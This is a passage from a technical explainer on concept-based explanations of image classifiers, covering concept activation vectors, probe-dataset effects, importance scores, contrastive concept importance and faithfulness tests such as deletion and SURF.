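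The datasets show different things. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close views of a person or animal on a bed. To measure the effect of such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the classifier's final layer with one trained to reproduce the original predictions on the probe pictures. The new layer received all 512 numbers but matched the original predictions only 63.7 per cent of the time with Pascal and 75.7 per cent with ADE20k. The match was 89.3 per cent for a bird classifier whose probe and training pictures came from the same collection. An explanation that uses the classifier's own weights w_c avoids this loss, but the names it gives to directions still depend on the probe pictures.

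Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but they acknowledge that this is hard to do because few large datasets have concept labels. Small changes to the probe images can also alter concept-based explanations.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" with "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network first detects these objects and then uses them to classify the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that the objects should then be easier to detect than the room. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, and scored them with average precision, which is higher when pictures with the concept rank above pictures without it. They adjusted the scores so that rare and common concepts could be compared.

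Most concepts were harder to detect than the classes they are used to explain. The median score was 7.6 per cent for the concepts in Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes. For a dataset of birds, the medians were 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species. For each of ten scenes, at least one of the five concepts that an existing method ranked as most important was harder to detect than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

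Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that learnability is a necessary condition for a correct explanation. That seems too strong, because a network could recognise bathrooms by combining many weak cues that are each hard to detect alone, and small objects have little effect on a vector that averages over the whole picture. But the result undermines the more natural reading, in which the network reliably recognises a bathtub and uses that to classify the scene as a bathroom. When a concept scores 11 per cent, the direction named after it probably responds to something broader, such as white tiles or the room as a whole.

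### Separating a concept and moving along it

The low similarity between CAVs from different datasets may also arise because a CAV is the direction that best separates the example pictures, which need not be the direction in which the concept moves the activation.

Suppose a network has two neurons, and stripes move the activation along (1, 0) while grass moves it along (1, 1). The first neuron is a poor detector of stripes because grass also raises it. Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the grass, so the best separating direction, which is the CAV, is (1, −1). If a class has the weights (0, 1), adding stripes to a picture leaves the class's logit unchanged, because (1, 0)·(0, 1) = 0. But a step along the CAV lowers the logit by 1, so the CAV would suggest that stripes lower the logit.

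Statisticians call the separating direction a filter and the direction of movement a pattern. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much the neurons vary and how they vary together, the least-squares filter satisfies

filter ∝ Σ⁻¹ · pattern

The filter and the pattern are certain to coincide only if the activations vary equally in all directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the filter as where the concept "can be detected" and the pattern as "where it is". If the filter direction is removed from the activations, one detector stops working, but another linear detector can still find the concept. Removing the pattern direction instead eliminates all the information about the concept that a linear detector could use.

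Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed using the pattern as the CAV. With yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the mean activation of pictures with the concept minus the mean activation of those without it. They tested it on concepts they could add or change: timestamps on pictures of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts of synthetic birds. The true direction was the change in activation between two versions of a picture, one with the concept and one without. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the usual CAV, while the usual CAV was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

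The difference also affected conclusions about the classifiers. Each class of synthetic bird had exactly one defining part, so an accurate classifier had to use that part. Pattern CAVs detected this dependence fully in all three networks. Ordinary CAVs did so in a ResNet-18 but understated it in the other two.

Patterns are therefore better for measuring how a concept affects a logit, and filters are better for detecting whether a picture contains it. But a pattern doesn't separate concepts that occur together. If the pictures of stripes also contain more grass, the difference between the means includes grass. Pahde and colleagues mostly avoided this by adding the concepts artificially, and left correlated concepts to future work.

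The CAVs of Ramaswamy and colleagues were filters, so they depend on Σ, which in turn depends on everything else in the probe pictures. Some of the disagreement between their two datasets may therefore come from the different backgrounds the filters had to cancel, rather than from different directions for "bag" or "rock". Comparing the patterns from the two datasets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the backgrounds.

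### Layers, correlated concepts and position

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three other ways in which a CAV can differ from the concept it is named after in *Explaining Explainability*. They built a synthetic dataset, Elements, whose pictures contain several simple objects. Each object has a colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position. Because the researchers decide which combinations of these properties occur and which define a class, they know what an accurate classifier has to use. They measured sensitivity with the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. They then compared this score with the score for random CAVs.

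They first asked whether CAVs for the same concept in two layers are equivalent. If f is the part of the network between the layers, equivalence means that

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every activation a. They proved that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with every step of v₁, which is very unlikely in a trained network. In a ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" in two layers were more consistent than random vectors but not equivalent, and even directly optimising the second vector did not close the gap.

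As a result, a concept's apparent effect on a class can change sign between layers. In a classifier trained on Elements, crosses appeared to count in favour of "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although CAVs for shapes were over 93 per cent accurate in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement on the sign from 0, when the layers are evenly split, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Even splits were rare, but 23 per cent of the Elements scores and 14 per cent of the ImageNet scores were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign to the rest. A "stripes" direction in the penultimate layer may therefore differ in meaning from one in an earlier layer.

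One test of correlated concepts used classifiers trained on three versions of the Elements dataset. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, they were slightly similar. When every triangle was red and nothing else was, they were almost the same. Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative similarity, so the "red" CAV also meant "not blue" and "not green".

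Even the small similarity was enough to produce a misleading result. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which is defined by texture and shape alone. The classifier recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to be using colour. This accuracy shows that the classifier didn't need red, but red may still have raised its score for the class a little.

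The third problem is that a CAV can encode position. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the CAV can come to mean "stripes on the left". A CAV from a layer before pooling has a block of weights for each position in the feature map, and the norm of each block shows how much that position matters. Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting these norms. They also deliberately made CAVs that encode position, and used them to show that a classifier trained to find striped triangles on the left was sensitive to stripes there but not clearly sensitive to stripes on the right. A CAV in the penultimate layer of a ResNet has no such blocks, since that layer comes after pooling.

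They also recommend training CAVs in several layers and checking that related concepts have the expected similarities. They tried this on a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using clinical concepts that experts had labelled. With random pictures as the negative examples, the CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50. With pictures labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. The TCAV scores looked convincing because irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers.

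However, the CAVs for opposites were often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because the two had the same negative examples, and they concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. Without the similarity check, a reader would probably have accepted the explanation because it agreed with medical knowledge.

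### Whether people can use concept images

A correct name is useful only if people can apply it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and gave them either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example pictures for each class. Participants given concepts marked the ones they saw in a picture, and the interface used the marks to compute a score for each of four classes. All participants then guessed which class the classifier had chosen. For every picture used, correct marks would give the right answer.

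| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct class | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For concept explanations, an answer counted as the "correct class" if the participant's marks gave the highest score to the class the classifier chose. Standard deviations were 22 to 30 percentage points, so the small advantage over example pictures could easily be chance. Eighty-two per cent of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32. This limit reflects preference and effort more than performance, since accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The participants had little experience with machine learning, and a developer looking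 for a fault might accept a longer list.

Fel and colleagues found a clearer benefit for CRAFT. Their participants studied pictures with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for new pictures. The researchers measured utility as these participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanations, so values above 1 mean the explanation helped.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
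|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concept images only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best pixel heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The husky and wolf classifier had a bias that participants could discover. In the last session, participants given the full CRAFT explanation predicted its output correctly 95.5 per cent of the time, against 62.9 per cent for those given no explanation. Concept images alone were only slightly better than the best heatmap on this task. On the fox task, which tested complex failures, no method improved on having no explanation, and CRAFT made people's predictions less accurate. Concept images may be most useful when the classifier relies on one visible cue that a person can put into words.

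Other studies test whether the images for a concept belong together. Fel and colleagues showed people five crops, one of which came from a different concept. Machine-learning experts found the intruder 70 per cent of the time and laypeople 61 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This shows that the groups are coherent, but people can find the intruder for different reasons. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives an example in which the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Its user study therefore also asked people to name the concepts. *ConEx* (2026) measures how similar different people's descriptions of a concept are. Agreement on a name still doesn't show that the classifier responds to the property named.

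Two experiments on railway safety suggest that people overlook the properties that matter most for finding faults. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people scenes with a person near railway tracks. Each scene came with a simulated AI's decision on whether it was dangerous, and with image snippets that supposedly represented the concept the AI had used. In one condition, the snippets matched the scene only in a surface feature such as clothing. Only 42 per cent of the names people gave these concepts mentioned a surface feature, and some people just wrote "person" or "man".

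In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) varied which features stayed the same across five concept images. If every image has the same background as the scene, the AI may be relying on the background. The 59 participants had watched a video explaining that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will handle other pictures well. They still gave the AI an average of 55.0 points out of 100 when the background was always the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forty were largely indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same and only 5 preferred it to vary. The ratings measured approval, so some participants may have noticed the repeated background without minding it.

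## Scoring how much a concept matters to the decision

A direction can have a clear name without affecting the decision, so an explanation also needs a score for how much each concept matters. In the penultimate layer, the natural candidate is the contribution u_k (v_k·w_c). The coefficient u_k varies from image to image, while the slope v_k·w_c stays fixed.

### What the common scores become

Many importance scores began as methods for making pixel heatmaps. In 2023, Fel and colleagues adapted them to concepts and derived the form each one takes when only a linear step remains before the output.

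Occlusion sets one coefficient to zero and records how far the logit falls, which is exactly the contribution. Integrated gradients moves the coefficients in a straight line from a baseline u′ to their actual values and adds up the slope along the way:

(u_k − u′_k) ∫₀¹ (∂z_c/∂u_k) dα = (u_k − u′_k)(v_k·w_c)

With a baseline of zero, this is again the contribution. (Fel and colleagues mistakenly print an extra factor of ½ here. The scores have to add up to the total change in the logit, so the factor doesn't belong, but it doesn't affect the ranking.) If the baseline is instead each concept's average coefficient, a concept gets credit only for being stronger or weaker than usual.

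CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1 and measures the share of the resulting output variance that comes from each concept, including its interactions with other concepts. In a linear step, concepts don't interact, and each one adds a variance of one twelfth of its squared contribution. Its index is therefore its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions.

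| Score | Value in the penultimate layer |
|---|---|
| Gradient | v_k·w_c |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient under small random changes) | v_k·w_c |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient under the same changes) | 0 for every concept |
| Gradient times input | u_k (v_k·w_c) |
| Integrated gradients from zero | u_k (v_k·w_c) |
| Occlusion | u_k (v_k·w_c) |
| RISE (average logit with concept k intact and the others randomly weakened) | ½ u_k (v_k·w_c), plus an amount that is the same for every concept |
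| Total Sobol index | [u_k (v_k·w_c)]² / Σ_j [u_j (v_j·w_c)]² |
| TCAV score | 1 if v_k·w_c is positive, otherwise 0 |

In this layer, a step along the CAV raises the logit either for all of a class's pictures or for none, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A barely positive slope scores the same as a steep one. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the slope instead of its sign. They repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. In this layer, that test only checks whether the slope keeps the same sign when the CAV is retrained.

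In ICE, Zhang and colleagues use the slope as the importance score. NMF doesn't fix the scale of v_k and u_k. Doubling v_k and halving u_k leaves the reconstruction and the contribution unchanged but doubles the slope, so slopes are comparable only between directions of the same length. Even then, a concept with a steep slope may be absent from the picture.

### A zebra and a horse

Suppose a picture contains three concepts, and the residual and the constants are zero.

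| Concept | Coefficient | Slope for zebra | Slope for horse | Contribution to zebra | Contribution to horse | Zebra minus horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged body | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Stripes | 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Saddle | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Which concept matters most for "zebra" depends on the score. The body has the largest contribution, stripes have the largest positive slope, and the saddle has the steepest slope, which is negative. The Sobol indices are 0.50 for the body, 0.32 for stripes and 0.18 for the saddle. On a bar chart of these indices, the saddle would look like modest evidence for a zebra, although it lowers the zebra logit by 1.5.

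### What the optimality theorems prove

Fel and colleagues also adapted three heatmap tests to evaluate importance scores. C-Deletion removes the concepts one at a time, starting with the highest score, by setting their coefficients to zero. It records the output after each step, and a smaller area under the resulting curve is better. C-Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and adds the concepts back in the same order, so a larger area is better. C-μFidelity removes random sets of m concepts and computes the correlation between the fall in the output and the sum of the removed concepts' scores. The best possible value is 1.

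Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are all provably optimal in the penultimate layer on the three tests: deletion, insertion and C-μFidelity. After each deletion or insertion, the logit is a constant plus the contributions of the concepts still present. Keeping the n largest contributions therefore gives the highest logit possible with n concepts, and removing the n largest gives the lowest logit possible after n removals. Any score that ranks concepts by contribution is thus optimal for deletion and insertion. For C-μFidelity, the fall in the logit is exactly the sum of the removed contributions, so scores equal to the contributions give a correlation of 1 between the two. RISE also reaches 1 because its scores are half the contributions plus a constant, which doesn't change the correlation when the removed sets are of equal size.

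Ranking concepts by Sobol index can give a worse deletion curve than ranking them by contribution. For the horse logit, the order by contribution is body, stripes, saddle, and deleting the concepts in that order takes the logit from 2.7 to −0.3, −0.5 and 0. The Sobol indices put the saddle second, because its contribution of −0.5 is larger in size than the 0.2 from stripes. Deleting in that order takes the logit from 2.7 to −0.3, 0.2 and 0.

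Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with TCAV for CRAFT on more than 100,000 images, and the Sobol ranking did better. This is expected in the penultimate layer, where a TCAV score on the logit can only sort concepts into two groups.

The theorems hold only in the penultimate layer, because in earlier layers the effect of one concept can depend on the others. When Fel and colleagues tested eight scores on successive blocks of a ResNet-50, all three measures tended to improve towards the end of the network.

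Even in this layer, the theorems establish less than the word "optimal" suggests. They take the dictionary as given, but two dictionaries can split the same logit into different contributions and both get a perfect C-μFidelity of 1. An explanation built from random directions would also score 1. The tests start from the reconstructed activation, so they ignore the residual, and they remove concepts in combinations that real pictures may never produce. The theorems do show that once the dictionary and the output are fixed, there is no reason to estimate importance by random sampling, because each concept's contribution can be computed exactly with one multiplication.

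### Why a single logit can mislead

The four-legged body contributes more to the zebra logit than anything else in the picture, but it contributes even more to the horse logit. If these were the only two classes, the probability of "zebra" would be 57 per cent. Removing the body would raise it to 69 per cent, while removing the stripes would lower it to 18 per cent, so the stripes explain why the classifier chose "zebra" over "horse".

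The problem is more general than this example. Take any vector q and add it to the weight vector of every class. Each logit rises by the same amount, h·q, so the softmax gives exactly the same probabilities. But the contribution of each concept to each logit changes by u_k (v_k·q). In the example, one can choose q so that it lowers the slopes for the body by 0.5, leaves those for stripes alone and raises those for the saddle by 1.5. The contributions then become:

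| Concept | Contribution to zebra | Contribution to horse | Zebra minus horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged body | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stripes | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Saddle | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

This classifier assigns every picture the same probabilities as the original classifier does, but only the last column has stayed the same. The body no longer contributes to "zebra", and its TCAV score for that class has dropped from 1 to 0.

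Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this argument about pixel heatmaps. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities or the training loss. They concluded that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and recommended that deletion tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of in a logit.

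In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated the effect on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. The output probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them did not change. But heatmaps computed from the logits now highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

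These manipulations are deliberate, and ordinary training probably limits such shifts. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not push a classifier to relate image features to a shift of all the logits. In the final layer, plain gradient descent on the classification loss therefore never changes the average of the class weight vectors. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, then shrinks that average towards zero. Subtracting the average from every w_c before computing contributions also removes any q that someone has added.

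A contribution computed this way compares the class with the average of all the classes, which helps explain the large score for the body. A four-legged body separates zebras from fire engines and most other things in ImageNet, even though it doesn't separate them from horses.

Scoring concepts by their effect on the probability also removes the ambiguity. The slope of the log-probability is

∂ log p_c/∂u_k = v_k·(w_c − Σ_j p_j w_j)

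This compares class c with an average in which the most likely classes count most. The slope now differs between images, so multiplying it by the coefficient no longer splits the output exactly. The slope also approaches zero for every concept as p_c approaches 1, which makes confident predictions hard to explain. Using the difference between two logits avoids both problems.

### Contrastive concept importance

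Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, score concepts by their effect on the margin z_a − z_b between a target class a and a chosen alternative b, called the foil. They apply integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which in the penultimate layer gives

u_k v_k·(w_a − w_b)

A positive score favours the target and a negative score favours the foil. These are the numbers in the last column of the zebra example. (Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed a different contrast, relative TCAV, which trains a CAV to separate two concepts, such as stripes and dots, and measures its effect on one class.)

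Visser and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each target class, they extracted ten concepts from the penultimate layer with NMF. Their main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, two similar breeds that the network often confuses. One concept from the beagle dictionary strongly favoured the foxhound, although its ordinary importance score did not reflect this. Another was important for "beagle" in general but did much less to separate the two breeds.

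For 202 pairs of classes, they then removed the two highest-ranked concepts directly from the original activations. Removing the concepts with the top contrastive scores moved the margin more than removing random concepts. Contrastive scores also did better than ordinary importance scores, especially for concepts that favour the foil.

Part of this result is guaranteed, because the margin is linear, like a single logit, and the optimality theorems therefore also apply to it, with w_a − w_b in place of w_c. When concepts are deleted from the reconstruction, no other ranking can do better than ranking by contribution to the margin. The test on original activations is more informative, because the directions overlap and the residual remains. It suggests that the rankings are still useful outside the reconstruction, but Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores,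 because NMF loses information.

Another experiment tested whether the top concepts are specific to the pair. For 12 target classes, the researchers chose foils that were progressively less related to the target, using the tree of categories on which ImageNet is based. They changed the top two concepts and compared the effect on the margin, Δ_fine, with the effect on a broader contrast, Δ_group, such as dogs against everything else:

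specificity = Δ_fine / (Δ_fine + Δ_group)

A value of 0.5 means both effects are equally large. Specificity tended to rise as the foil became less related and as the broader group grew. For the beagle and the foxhound, specificity was lower when the broader group was dogs or carnivores. So even the concepts that best separated the two breeds affected how strongly the network scored the picture as a dog.

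This may be a limit of the dictionary. Ten directions fitted to pictures of beagles may not include one for what distinguishes a beagle from a foxhound. The distinction would then be in the residual, which adds r·(w_a − w_b) to the margin. The margin between similar classes is often small, so this term could easily determine the label. It is therefore even more important to include a bar for the residual in a contrastive bar chart than in an ordinary one.

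The choice of dictionary also makes the method asymmetric. Comparing beagles with foxhounds can give different concepts and scores depending on which breed's pictures were used to find the directions. Visser and colleagues suggest shared dictionaries, such as those from sparse autoencoders, as a next step.

They also split each contrastive score into support for the target, u_k (v_k·w_a), and suppression of the foil, −u_k (v_k·w_b). Several beagle concepts raised both the beagle and the foxhound logits, and the two effects largely cancelled. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle. The split is less reliable than the total, because adding a vector q to all the class weights changes the two parts by opposite amounts. Whether a concept counts as "shared" evidence therefore depends on an offset that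 the probabilities don't determine. Subtracting the average class weights first would at least give the split a definite meaning.

Contrastive scores might also help where ordinary concept explanations have failed. CRAFT did not help people predict how a classifier would tell red foxes from kit foxes. Its Sobol indices rank concepts for one class at a time and have no sign, so they can't show which fox a concept is evidence for. Nobody has tested whether contrastive scores would help people more.

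### Directions that the final layer ignores

Some directions have no effect on any class. A ResNet-50 has 1,000 classes and 2,048 numbers in its penultimate layer, h. Its logits depend on h only through 1,000 weight vectors, so h can move along at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and 999 of these differences determine the rest, so at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 independent directions leave the probabilities unchanged.

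A random direction in this space has, on average, at least 51 per cent of its squared length in those dimensions. The margin between two classes a and b depends only on h·(w_a − w_b), so 2,047 of the 2,048 dimensions have no effect on it. A ResNet-18 has the same 1,000 classes but only 512 numbers in this layer, so there may be no direction that leaves every class score unchanged.

The ignored dimensions can hold recognisable content. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map from a classifier's activations to CLIP's image space, where the angle between a picture and a caption measures how well they match. They moved ResNet-50 activations towards captions such as "an image of a jellyfish", but only along directions that leave the classifier's logits unchanged. Pictures generated from the resulting activations shifted visibly towards jellyfish, starfish, pirates,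 jeeps and camels.

They measured this for pictures of sports cars in five networks. In each network, they chose the step so that the activation mapped into CLIP's space turned by 40 degrees. The table shows how much the angle to the jellyfish caption changed. Yadid and colleagues consider changes below roughly 3 degrees barely perceptible.

| Network | Change in angle to "jellyfish" |
|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 12.4° |
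| ResNet-50 | 12.0° |
| ResNeXt-101 | 11.2° |
| BiT-ResNet | 9.2° |
| DinoViT | 5.0° |

Yadid and colleagues interpret the low value for DinoViT, a vision transformer, as resistance to this kind of manipulation. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that DinoViT's activations can change in far fewer directions without affecting the logits. In the supplementary code for *Make it SING* (2026), these activations have a length of 1,024, so with 1,000 classes only 24 dimensions are guaranteed to leave the logits unchanged, compared with 1,048 in ResNet-50.

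The researchers constructed these activations by arithmetic, and perhaps no photograph would produce them. But the ignored part of real activations also carries information. When Yadid and colleagues removed it, the match with the caption for the correct class usually changed by less than 1 degree in DinoViT, and by larger and more variable amounts in ResNet-50. *ViM* (2022) describes how this part, which does not affect the classification, can help detect pictures unlike those the network was trained on.

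A CAV can therefore detect a concept accurately and still have no influence on the label. The same can happen with a direction from a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the whole activation, including the parts that the final layer ignores. Computing v_k·(w_a − w_b) for the classes of interest takes almost no time, so it makes sense to do it before trying to name the direction.

### One picture and a whole class

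A contribution describes one picture. The obvious way to score a concept for a class is to average its contributions over the class's pictures, which gives the average coefficient times the slope. When coefficients are non-negative, as in NMF, a concept's contributions to a logit never have opposite signs. For example, if the slope for saddles is negative, a saddle lowers the zebra logit in every picture that contains one, by varying amounts.

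Averages can hide large differences between pictures. A concept that contributes 4.0 in 5 per cent of the pictures and nothing in the rest has the same average as one that contributes 0.2 everywhere. The first might determine the label in those few pictures, while the second might never change it.

Fel and colleagues therefore proposed two further measures for a class. Prevalence is based on how often a concept is the most important one in a picture. Reliability is the classifier's accuracy on the pictures where that concept is the most important. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 per cent of the pictures. A pile of round, yellow objects was much less reliable, as the classifier was right only 40 per cent of the time when this concept was the most important.

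They also arranged the pictures on a map so that those with similar concept scores lie close together. Pictures can be neighbours because the classifier relied on the same concepts, even if their activations differ. The map helped explain some errors. The network labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

Prevalence counts only the top concept, so a concept that always comes second has a prevalence of zero. Reliability measures only correlation, and piles of yellow fruit may be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the concept. The 40 per cent figure also comes from at most a tenth of the pictures.

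The two measures also depend on which score is used to choose the most important concept. The picture in the example would count towards the prevalence of "four-legged body" if concepts were ranked by their contribution to the zebra logit, but towards that of "stripes" if they were ranked by their contribution to the margin over "horse". The second count is more useful for finding out why a classifier confuses two classes, and the natural class to compare against is the one with the second-highest score.

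## Testing whether the explanation reproduces the classifier

The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit of the rebuilt activation, but the classifier computes its logit from the original activation, and many methods report scores other than contributions. Researchers therefore check explanations against the classifier's actual output, either by deleting concepts and measuring how much the output falls or by trying to predict the output from the explanation alone.

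### Deleting concepts

A deletion test removes concepts in order of importance. If the order is right, the output should fall quickly. Kumar and Ahuja collected the tests that came with earlier methods and found that each method had its own, with no comparison between them. (In the table, HU-MCD is the version of MCD by Grobrügge and colleagues, and CDISCO is a method that uses singular value decomposition and scores its directions with gradients.)

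| Method | What it deletes | How | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Paints them grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Fills the gap with plausible content | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Masks them so that the network largely ignores the area | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Paints them grey | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Weights of the network | Sets them to zero | Accuracy |
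| CRAFT | Concept coefficients | Sets them to zero | Logit of the class |

One objection is that there is no agreed way to delete a concept. A deletion should remove the concept completely and leave the others alone. Painting a zebra's flank grey removes the stripes, but it also removes the outline of the body and adds a grey shape. Setting a coefficient to zero instead gives a result that depends on the rest of the dictionary. In the earlier example, the activation (3, 1) and the class weights (2, −1) gave a logit of 5. Deleting the direction (1, 0) lowers the logit to −1 if the other direction is (0, 1), and to 1 if the other direction is (1, 1). Averaging the output over all the values the concept could take would be more accurate, but Kumar and Ahuja point out that this takes a lot of computation with so many dimensions.

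They also object that altered inputs may be unlike any the network has processed, and a non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. In earlier research on heatmaps, an attack changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which made the explanations hide the model's dependence on an undesirable feature. Kumar and Ahuja extend the argument to deleted weights and coefficients, and conclude that deletion tests are too unreliable to use.

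That goes too far for coefficients in the penultimate layer. Only a linear step remains, so deleting a concept lowers the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, even if no real picture could produce the altered activation. But the deletion test is too easy here. It can show that a ranking is wrong, but not that the listed concepts are enough to account for the logit. By the optimality theorems, ranking by contribution gets the best possible score with any dictionary. If the real logit is 10 and the listed concepts contribute 0.6 and 0.4, deleting them in that order gives a perfect curve, even though they account for only a tenth of the logit.

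### Predicting the output from the explanation

A surrogate test feeds the explanation of each picture to a simple rule, the surrogate, without changing the picture. It measures how far the surrogate's output is from the classifier's, averaged over many pictures. The result depends on the choice of surrogate and error measure.

The surrogate in ICE rebuilds the activation by multiplying the coefficients by the dictionary, then applies the classifier's final layer. Zhang and colleagues report the relative error in the logit of the correct class and the share of pictures whose top class stays the same. When the activation comes from the penultimate layer, the surrogate's logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and the constant, so its error is r·w_c.

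ConceptSHAP searches for directions that keep as much of the classifier's accuracy as possible, and divides the credit among them with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Its surrogate is a small neural network with two layers, trained to turn the coefficients back into an activation, which then goes through the classifier's final layer. The result is a completeness score:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance accuracy)

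If the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, the surrogate 70 per cent and a random guess 1 per cent, the completeness is 69/89, or about 0.78.

Kumar and Ahuja criticize these surrogates for three reasons. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores, so an explanation could show the wrong scores without being rated any lower. Both judge only one class per image. They also consider both surrogates too complex, because they think a surrogate should resemble the calculation a reader would make to get from the explanation to the label. They counted about 614,000 operations for ICE's surrogate, 205 million for ConceptSHAP's and 200 for their own.

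The complaint about complexity is fair for ConceptSHAP, whose surrogate has about a million trained weights and may use information in the coefficients that no reader could find. The complaint mostly doesn't apply to ICE, because its surrogate is also a short weighted sum once the slopes v_k·w_c are computed in advance. ICE's test is still useful for the narrower purpose of measuring what the dictionary loses, regardless of which importance scores go with it.

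### How SURF works

Kumar and Ahuja's own test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), has no trained parts. For each picture it proceeds as follows:

1. For each class c, compute the coefficients u_ck of the picture's activation in the dictionary for that class.
2. Multiply each coefficient by the importance α_ck that the explanation gives the concept, and add the products:

   ẑ_c = Σ_k α_ck u_ck

3. Apply the softmax to these logits to get probabilities p̂_c.
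4. Compare both with the classifier's own logits z_c and probabilities p_c:

   logit error = (1/C) Σ_c |z_c − ẑ_c|

   probability error = ½ Σ_c |p_c − p̂_c|

C is the number of classes. SURF averages both errors over the test pictures. A probability error of 0.2 means that a fifth of the total probability would have to move to other classes for the surrogate to match the classifier.

The formula in step 2 has the same form as the final layer, apart from the constant. The classifier's own weights fit it exactly if the direction of w_c is the only concept for class c and the length of w_c is its importance. If a method uses the slopes v_k·w_c as its importances, the products in step 2 are the concepts' contributions.

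The logit error and the probability error are meant to complement each other, because either can be small when the other is large. Suppose a classifier has 101 classes and gives one of them a logit of 8 and the rest 0, which makes the top class 97 per cent likely. A surrogate that outputs 0.8 for that class and 0 for the rest has an average logit error of only 0.07, because only one logit is wrong. But it gives the top class a probability of 2 per cent, so its probability error is 0.95. A surrogate that outputs 8 for the top class and −5 for the rest has a probability error of only 0.03 but a logit error of about 5.

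### What random explanations reveal

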